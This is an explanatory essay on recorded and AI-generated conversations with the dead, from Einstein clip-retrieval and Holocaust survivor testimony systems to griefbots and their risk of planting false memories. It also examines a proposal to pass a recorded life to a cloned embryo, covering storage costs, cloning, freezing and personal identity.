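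The search methods came partly from Lycos, a web search engine that also began at Carnegie Mellon. A word counts for more if it occurs often in one clip and rarely in the others. In the usual formula, its score is *f* × log(*N*/*n*), where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the clip, *N* is the number of clips, and *n* is the number of clips that contain it. With 500 clips and base-10 logarithms, a word found in only five clips scores 2 each time it occurs, while a word found in half of them scores 0.3.

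This can still pick the wrong clip. A clip about the countries colonised in the last century might outscore the one that answers "When do you think there may be a colony in space?" The inventors therefore gave extra weight to matches with the recorded question. For example, if the history clip scores 4 on its answer and the space clip scores 3 on its question, counting question matches one and a half times raises the space clip's score to 4.5, so it is chosen.

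If the best score falls below a threshold, the program plays a stock reply. Marinelli and Stevens recorded one set for speech the software had misheard ("Could you please rephrase that question?") and another to deflect out-of-bounds questions. Each set had 15 to 30 replies, to limit repetition. The evasions helped users forget they were talking to a machine, presumably because people dodge questions too.

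The matching also went wrong in more interesting ways. Kiernan asked what advice Einstein could offer young scientists and heard a speech about the value of living alone in a lighthouse. The clip was probably matched on its words, since it mentions young people and scientific problems. Reddy's film has a subtler mistake. When a professor asks whether quantum theory is correct, Einstein replies that the more success it has, "the sillier it looks". He did write that, but in 1912, thirteen years before physicists worked out the quantum mechanics that the professor is asking about. The conversation therefore presents his genuine words as an opinion of a later theory.

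Stevens, a former physicist, had also forgotten to include Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, which Einstein explained in one of his 1905 papers. The program barely kept track of the conversation, so a user who kept asking the same question would get similar answers each time, although the patent describes a check for this.

A synthetic interview cost between $70,000 and $200,000 to make, or $140 to $400 per clip for a collection the size of Einstein's. Few families would pay that. But the team also recorded a recent graduate answering about 120 questions in roughly an hour, which suggests that recording living people as themselves costs much less. Marinelli and Stevens hoped to record parents and grandparents this way for descendants who would never meet them.

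### Recording a Holocaust survivor

The most serious use of the idea has been to preserve conversations with Holocaust survivors. The USC Shoah Foundation, which collects their testimony, and USC's Institute for Creative Technologies built a system now called Dimensions in Testimony. Pinchas Gutter, a survivor of several concentration camps, answered the questions himself, so the system needed no actor.

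*New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team chose what to ask Gutter. They started with questions that survivors commonly hear, consulted historians, trauma specialists and museum staff, and collected more questions from people who had seen a film about him. They also added prompts for stories they already knew he could tell. After the first recordings, they let people talk to the unfinished system and used the questions it couldn't answer well to plan a second round. This is a good remedy for gaps like the missing Brownian motion, because it relies on users to find them. The team prepared more than 2,000 prompts and recorded over 1,700 replies.

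During filming, Gutter wore identical outfits on successive days so that clips from different days would match, and a mirror let him see his interviewer while looking straight at the camera. Other cameras stood every six degrees around a half-circle so that future displays could show him from any angle in front. The team refused to smooth the transitions between clips with animation, preferring a visible dissolve that showed where each answer began.

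The matching software learned from pairs of questions and answers. From the words of a new question, it predicted which words a good answer would contain and ranked the recordings accordingly. Its designers set a confidence threshold, below which Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question or changes the subject. Raising the threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones. The designers accepted losing some right answers because asking a visitor to repeat a question does less damage than having a survivor answer a question about his sister with a story about food. The software also avoided repeating a recent answer if another one was good enough.

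In tests, the recordings contained an answer to 95 percent of visitors' questions, but the system found an appropriate one only a little over two-thirds of the time. In most other cases, it asked the visitor to repeat the question or changed the subject. The main remaining problem was understanding the question and finding the right clip.

Students seemed to respond well to the recording. Of the 25 who used the system, 72 percent said they could connect with the survivor's story, compared with 57 percent of the 28 who met a living survivor. The recording held the attention of 80 percent of its group, compared with everyone in the other group. Because the groups were small and the survivors told different stories, the comparison doesn't show which works better. Museum guides also relayed the students' questions and sometimes rephrased them. One student admitted to asking vaguer questions to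 suit the system, which would improve its score without improving the conversation.

A study of a similar project in Munich, Learning with Digital Testimonies, was less encouraging about the matching. In *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses*, Kolb and Kranzlmüller (2021) had 46 people question a German-language recording of the survivor Abba Naor for about half an hour. The participants estimated that 63 percent of the answers fitted their questions, while the project's target was 90 percent. Only 15 percent of participants were satisfied with the answers, though 41 percent felt they were talking to a real person and 88 percent wanted such recordings in schools or museums. Some of those who did not want them there worried that visitors would blame the survivor for a foolish answer.

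Dimensions in Testimony has spread despite these faults. A visitor who saw it in one museum wrote in Longreads (2025) that 11 other institutions, on three continents, also have it. The visitor left the theatre early, troubled by the thought of a grandmother giving the same answer, pixel for pixel, for the hundredth time.

### Replaying and inventing

The answers repeat because the system can only play what the person recorded. It can retrieve an unsuitable recording, as the lighthouse answer shows, but the person on the screen did say those words. A language model instead generates a likely continuation of the conversation, so it can answer questions that nobody thought to record. If it has no information about a holiday in 1974, it may make up a plausible one.

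Kolb and Kranzlmüller considered generating new answers for Naor and decided against it. They thought convincing fakes might soon be possible, but feared that invented answers would undermine the credibility of the whole testimony. Their decision seems right for evidence of a crime that some people deny. A better compromise is to let a language model interpret the question and choose the clip, but not write the answer. That would address the part of the system that failed most often without changing the testimony.

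Families can now buy both recorded and generated conversations. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes StoryFile, which offers interactive video interviews recorded in advance, and other services that generate new conversation. Heather Maio and Stephen Smith, who had both worked on the Gutter recording, helped found StoryFile. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 and began arranging for families to keep their recordings if it closed. To reach a great-great-great-grandchild, the files would have to last about a century longer than the company.

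### Talking to griefbots

A griefbot is a program, now usually built on a language model, that imitates a particular dead person in conversation. Most of its users are mourners who want to talk with someone they knew, rather than students who want to talk with Einstein.

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tested two versions of a program on 16 people aged 22 to 50. One version spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"), and the other spoke about that person in the third person ("she misses you"). Each participant used both versions, in random order, for about twenty minutes each. A researcher pasted the participants' messages into GPT-4, checked the replies and sent them back, which took 60 to 90 seconds per reply.

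Participants generally preferred the first-person version. One said it brought badly needed closure. Another thanked her grandmother for keeping a childhood promise to visit after death. Several people still called the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as something else.

The participants cared more about tone than facts. One man lost interest when his simulated stepfather used a greeting the real one would never have used, even though the biographical details were right. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from, though it would suit almost anybody. GPT-4 had only a brief description of each dead person, so the users must have supplied much of the resemblance themselves.

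For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. Seventeen of them had set up Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, to play the dead person.

Most users reported emotional relief. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another woman called her simulation a crutch. Users also worked hard to maintain the likeness, correcting the programs ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way") or making excuses for them. One man blamed his simulated uncle's memory lapses on old age.

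Both studies are good evidence that griefbots can comfort people, but poor evidence about how often they do. Manning and colleagues saw each person only once. Li and Lan recruited on social media, where people were already discussing digital mourning. They excluded anyone who had given up on a griefbot within a month. Neither study measured whether grief eased more than it would have without the griefbot.

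### False memories of the dead

The woman with the crutch also gave Li and Lan their most troubling example. When she showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and asked the researchers whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up.

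In "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 3 November 2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward argues that AI simulations of the dead can distort people's memories of them, according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). A program might add a detail to a shared memory, such as a scarf, that fits the person who died. If that person was the only other witness, nobody can correct it. After a few retellings, the mourner may remember the scene but not where it came from.

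The last step has experimental support. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, reports on an American study in which a chatbot slipped small errors into conversations. Users formed more false memories and fewer correct ones. The experimenters planted those errors deliberately, whereas a griefbot makes its own while generating replies meant to be companionable.

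Mourners also reshape their memories of the dead without chatbots. A user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) pointed out that people have long talked at graves and imagined the answers. Psychologists regard remembering as reconstruction, and families idealize relatives who have died. Telakivi, writing in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, goes further and argues that chatbots can be something like social partners in a shared process of remembering. Relatives who reminisce also get things wrong, and people don't usually advise the bereaved to avoid them.

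This reply answers one of the complaints well. Li and Lan found that users idealised the dead, and one woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that. People also idealise the dead in photographs and eulogies. The reply is weaker on the scarf. At a grave, the mourner makes up both sides of the conversation and knows it. A cousin may have been there on the windy day, and other relatives can contradict an inaccurate story. The griefbot speaks in the voice of someone who was there, although it was not there itself.

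A stronger reply is that users notice errors. The granddaughter did question the scarf, and Li and Lan found that errors often broke the illusion for people. In interviews for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one participant expected to find a griefbot ridiculous if it differed greatly from the person remembered. But this protects people only from errors large enough to notice. Better programs will make fewer of those, and the invented details that remain will be plausible.

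On balance Ward's worry seems justified, though nobody knows how large the effect is. To measure it, researchers would need to write down what mourners remember before they start using a griefbot and ask them again months later. Developers could stop the programs from describing any event the user had not supplied, or have them label their guesses, which a recording doesn't need. Users might soon disregard the labels, though, given how quickly people in the Colorado study ignored the third-person version's introduction.

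### Simulated futures

In *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth*, Reddy added time travel to the future. People could visit possible futures by simulating them, and use what they found to plan. This is a different kind of problem because there are no recordings of the future, and a simulation can only compute what follows from its rules and starting conditions.

More computing power helps a great deal when the rules are well known. Weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, helped by faster computers and better observations, and forecasters can check their predictions every day. Someone planning a pension system has no equations as reliable as those for air and water, and may wait forty years to see the result.

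In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and giving the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. A government could use a panel of these simulated people to test the wording of a policy before announcing it. Predicting how the same people would behave after ten years under the policy is much harder, because they could not have told the interviewer that themselves.

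## Immortality: a recorded life and a clone to receive it

Reddy's substitute for immortality was meant to go further than a recording that can answer questions about a dead person. It would put the recorded life into a new living brain. Under his proposal, a person records everything they say and do, and somebody keeps a frozen embryo cloned from that person, perhaps until the fourth millennium, which begins in 3001. The clone then grows up in a "rapid, simulated learning environment" that teaches it the recorded life. Reddy thought the cycle could repeat every thousand years.

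Reddy credited Nathan Myhrvold with the point that cloning alone isn't enough, because DNA doesn't record experience. Myhrvold had estimated at ACM97 that the part of a genome unique to one person fits in about 1.2 megabytes, less than a floppy disk holds (quoted in Coding Horror's *Software*). Reddy allowed about 800 million times as much for a recorded life.

In the 2000 talk, Reddy offered his plan as an alternative to Hans Moravec's. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time and writes a program to imitate each layer. The patient presses a button to try out the imitation and, if satisfied, lets the surgeon remove the original tissue. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which can make backups. Reddy's plan is far easier to begin because it requires only cameras, disks and a clone,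 whereas Moravec's surgeon needs a complete understanding of how neurons work. However, Reddy's plan doesn't record anything inside the brain.

### The size of a life

Reddy said in 1997 that everything a person ever said would fit in a few terabytes, and everything they did and experienced in less than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). *Virtual Immortality* (Blanco-Losada, 1997) relayed a summary of a Business Week article about the idea, which counted 5,840 waking hours in a year, or sixteen a day. Eighty years would then contain 467,200 waking hours, or about 1.7 billion seconds. Spread over that time, a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) allows about 4.8 megabits per second, roughly what a streaming service uses for a high-definition film.

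Bell and Gray reached similar totals the same year, with 1.2 terabytes for a lifetime of compressed speech and a petabyte for video at four megabits per second. The petabyte figure is high, since their estimate of 20 gigabytes a day adds up to only 584 terabytes over eighty years. By 2000 Reddy thought "a few petabytes" would be needed.

Deb Roy of MIT later tried something close to this, putting cameras and microphones in the ceilings of his home. He recorded much of his son's first three years, collecting about 90,000 hours of video and 200 terabytes of data. That works out at 4.9 megabits per second of video, so Reddy's estimate was a good one.

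### What the disks cost

Reddy's price forecasts started well. In 1997 four gigabytes cost just under $400, and he predicted that four terabytes would cost about the same by 2010. His own rule of doubling every eighteen months gives only 1.6 terabytes, because thirteen years contain 8.67 doublings, a factor of about 406. But prices fell even faster than he predicted. Pricewatch's *Hard / Removable Drives* (2011) listed a two-terabyte disk for $92.99 on 5 January, or about $186 for four terabytes. For later years, Kretzschmar's *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (2026) includes receipts from eight years of buying disks for a home server.

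| Forecast | What that much disk space cost |
|---|---|
| 4 terabytes for under $400 by 2010 (the essay) | $186 in January 2011 |
| 30 terabytes for $100 by 2010 (the 2000 talk) | $1,395 in January 2011 |
| 30 petabytes for $100 by 2020 (the 2000 talk) | about $437,000 in October 2020 |
| 1 petabyte for $100 by 2025 (the essay) | about $14,000 in May 2025 |

The bolder forecasts of 2000 failed almost at once, and the 2020 one was wrong by a factor of more than four thousand. The essay's forecast for 2025 was wrong because the trend behind it ended. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage*, disk prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years from 1985 to 2015, but most of the fall came before 2011. Backblaze, which buys disks by the thousand, reports in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* that it paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.44 cents in November 2022, so the price halved every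 4.6 years. At that rate, a petabyte that cost $14,000 in 2025 would reach $100 in about 2058, eleven years after Reddy's fifty-year period ends.

Disk prices have since risen. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46% since September* covers the start of the rise in late 2025, and Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, attributes a doubling to demand from AI data centres. Kretzschmar paid $249.99 for a 20-terabyte disk in November 2024 and found the same model on sale for $549.99 two years later. At that price, a petabyte costs about $27,500. Reddy had allowed for a cartel or a technological barrier, but not for a surge in demand from other customers.

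None of this weakens the proposal much. A petabyte spread over eighty years is 12.5 terabytes a year, and even at the November 2026 price that would cost about $340 a year, or less than a dollar a day. Preserving the recording is harder than making it. Kretzschmar tries not to run a disk for more than five years, and on that schedule somebody would have to copy the recording onto new disks nearly two hundred times before 3001.

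### People who recorded their lives

Gordon Bell made the best-known attempt to record a life. *Digital Immortality* (Bell and Gray, 2001) describes his store of documents, photographs, music, email and video lectures, which he later expanded into MyLifeBits. The store then held about 12 gigabytes and was growing by two gigabytes a year, about six thousand times more slowly than Reddy's recorder would. Bell and Gray already thought that the real cost lay in capturing, organising and presenting the material. Bell later wore a camera around his neck that took pictures automatically. By 2016 he had stopped, and he told Computerworld that the project had not been adding much value to his life.

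Subscribers to a mailing list anticipated the difficulties in June 1997. One dreaded searching through "all that raw data" and asked what would happen to recordings of private or illegal acts. Knight (1997), in *Virtual Immortality*, replied that lawyers suing the tobacco industry had scanned documents that would have taken years to read and had found their evidence by keyword. He expected software agents to pick out the relevant parts of a life in the same way.

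Reddy was right about searching a recorded life. Small wearable recorders now turn the day's conversations into searchable text and summaries, and in 2025 Amazon and Meta each bought a company that makes such devices. Bee, the company Amazon bought, deletes the audio after transcribing it. A transcript is enough for reminders, but it would leave Reddy's clone with very little to relive.

Privacy has been harder to solve. Knight imagined switching off the recorder with a flick of the head, which would protect only the wearer. *Digital Immortality* raised but did not answer the question of what rights other people in the recording have. In California it is a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, so recording a whole life there without that consent would involve several thousand offences.

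### Keeping a clone for a thousand years

Scientists can already make the kind of cloned embryo Reddy wanted. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon grew cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and in 2014 another group did the same using skin cells from men aged 35 and 75. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a human clone, and many countries forbid attempts to produce one.

Experiments with monkeys suggest how dangerous cloning a person would be. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques cloned from the cells of a fetus. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, which is closer to Reddy's case, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogate mothers. Only two infants were born, and both soon died. In 2024 members of the same institute reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that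 forms the placenta, because the placenta often develops badly in clones.

Cattle are easier to clone, but the losses are still heavy. Global Times' *China clones calves from 16-year-old Bull* (2026) reports that researchers transferred 50 cloned embryos to 40 cows. Ten became pregnant, and six of those lost the pregnancy. That rate is acceptable for an agricultural institute but would not be for a doctor with human patients.

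Reddy's plan to clone the same person every millennium raises the question of whether clones can be cloned indefinitely. Teruhiko Wakayama's group in Japan tried this with mice, making each clone from the previous one. In 2013 the group reported 25 generations with no sign of decline. In 2026 it reported that mutations had built up in later generations and that the line had ended at the fifty-eighth, whose mice died soon after birth. At one clone per millennium, 58 generations would last 58,000 years, so Reddy's plan has more pressing problems. He could also avoid the limit by freezing a large batch of the original person's cells and making every clone from those.

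Freezing works well over the periods that anyone has tried. In July 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994, a record of about thirty years. Reddy's proposal requires freezing to work for at least thirty times as long. In liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, the chemistry of decay practically stops, but natural radiation still breaks DNA, and a frozen cell can't repair the breaks. The biologist Peter Mazur estimated in 1984 that this radiation would take 2,000 to 4,000 years to kill 63 percent of typical mammalian cells. If deaths follow the usual exponential curve, between 61 and 78 percent of the cells would survive for a thousand years, and lead shielding would save more. It would be wise to freeze many cells, because some survivors might carry mutations.

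The nitrogen is a bigger worry than the radiation because it boils away and someone has to keep replacing it. James Bedford is the only person still frozen of those whom American cryonics groups froze in the 1960s in the hope of reviving them. The others thawed within years, mostly because money or commitment ran out. Drying the cells might remove the need for nitrogen. *Healthy cloned offspring derived from freeze-dried somatic cells* reports 75 mice cloned from freeze-dried body cells, although in the least successful batch only 3 of 1,327 transferred embryos led to a birth.

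### Teaching somebody else's life

Even if the clone is born healthy and the disks still work, the lessons may take too long. *Digital Immortality* asked whether it will take a lifetime to see another's lifetime, and at normal speed it will. A clone who watched for sixteen hours a day from birth would be eighty when the recording ended and would have had no life of its own.

Reddy asked for a rapid environment so that the clone might finish living through the recording by the age of twenty, which would require playback at four times normal speed. Dillon Murphy and colleagues found in 2021 that students understood recorded lectures about as well at double speed as at normal speed, but did worse at higher speeds. Cutting the recording would have to save the rest of the time. Reddy expected software to condense *Gone with the Wind* into an hour without losing any of the fun, which is also a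 fourfold reduction. A good editor could probably cut much more from most lives, since so much of them is routine, but someone would have to decide which parts made the person who they were.

The amount to learn also grows with each generation, because Reddy said that each clone would learn "the cumulative experiences of all the generations". If every life adds eighty years of recordings and takes twenty years to learn, the second clone would finish learning at age forty and the fourth at eighty.

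A deeper limitation is that a camera records what happened in front of a person, but not what the person thought or felt. It might show that Reddy looked out of a train window for an hour in 1960, but not that he was homesick or that he solved a problem. Watching is also a poor way to learn a skill. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien showed people a video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. People who watched it twenty times were more confident that they could do the trick than people who watched it once, but they did no better when they tried.

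Recordings can help people remember events they lived through. Emma Berry and colleagues gave a woman with severe amnesia an automatic camera like Bell's. After looking through the pictures repeatedly, she could recall about 80 percent of the recorded events months later, far more than with a written diary. But she had been at those events, so the pictures were prompting memories that her brain had stored. A clone's brain would have no memories of the original person's life.

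Some evidence supports Reddy. Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half remembered at least something of the ride, which had never happened. So people can come to remember, as their own, events they know only from pictures and conversation, and a clone raised on such material might sincerely remember somebody else's childhood. But Wade's subjects made up the details themselves, and a clone would do the same for anything the recording didn't capture, namely everything the original person thought and felt.

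Moravec's approach is meant to capture what the camera misses. In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70 percent of 312 neuroscientists agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in its pattern of connections and their strengths. The respondents' median estimate was around a 40 percent chance that someone could in principle extract memories from a well-preserved brain. That is an opinion about what is possible, and nobody has yet read a personal memory out of a preserved human brain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. It took up 1.4 petabytes, more than Reddy allowed for a whole life, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than the sample. Even if the memories could be read perfectly, Reddy would still have to write them into the clone.

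### Would the clone be the same person?

According to bodily accounts of personal identity, a person is a particular living organism. The clone is a different organism, in effect an identical twin born a thousand years later, so on these accounts teaching it could not make it the same person.

Reddy's proposal is more plausible on psychological accounts, which hold that a person survives through an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that, from one day to the next, there must be at least half as many of these connections as nearly everybody ordinarily has. Parfit accepted connections with any cause, so a memory that reached the clone from a disk could still count. But Reddy's clone falls well short of the threshold, because most of what it learned would be more like thorough knowledge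 of a biography than memory.

Better recording and teaching might close the gap, but someone could then raise two clones on the same record. They would be two different people, so they could not both be the original, and neither would have the better claim. Parfit discussed a similar case in which surgeons transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body. He argued that the patient would survive if only one transplant worked, and that it would be odd if the success of the other amounted to the patient's death. He concluded that psychological connections are what matter in survival, not identity. These connections can be stronger or weaker, and they can hold with more than one person.

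On Parfit's view, it makes sense to say "close enough" about immortality. On a bodily account it does not, because being nearly the same organism as someone doesn't count as survival. For Reddy's claim to hold, Parfit must be right and the psychological connections between the person and the clone must be strong.

Many people will find Parfit's conclusion hard to accept if the clone finishes its education while the original person is still alive. Few would agree to be killed because their replacement was ready. Parfit thought that dying while a perfect replica carried on was about as good as ordinary survival, and that our horror at it rests on a mistaken idea of what we are. He may be right, but he was imagining a replica that had all of the original's memories.

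Philosophers are divided on personal identity. In the 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 44 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 19 percent a biological one. Twenty-seven percent said a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital copy, which is roughly Moravec's operation, and 54 percent said the person would die. For a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 35 percent said survival and 40 percent said death. The survey had no question about clones raised on video, but presumably fewer philosophers would have called that survival, since such a clone would keep much less of the original person than a digital copy or a teleported traveller.

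Reddy's substitute would therefore do nothing for someone who simply doesn't want to die. It might satisfy someone who wants their knowledge, stories and unfinished work to reach a person inclined to care about them, although a good archive and an interested great-grandchild would achieve most of that.

### The clone's interests

Reddy wrote about the clone as a container for someone else's life, but it would be a child. Under his plan, the child would spend its first twenty years in a simulator, learning to be a person who died a thousand years earlier. This would thoroughly violate what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them.

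Once the clone exists, its guardians can send it to an ordinary school, and keeping it in the simulator instead leaves it worse off. One could reply that all parents shape their children without asking, and that this child would not exist without the plan. Parfit made the second point famous as the non-identity problem, which is that it is difficult to say an act harms someone who would otherwise never have lived. That argument defends only the decision to create the clone, not how its guardians raise it afterwards.

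A kinder version would raise the clone like any other child and offer it the archive at eighteen. Some clones would be fascinated, and might learn useful things about their own health and temperament from someone with the same genes. Others would stop watching after an afternoon. Reddy's scheme would fail if the clone made that choice, because the original person's survival depends on the clone continuing to watch the recording.
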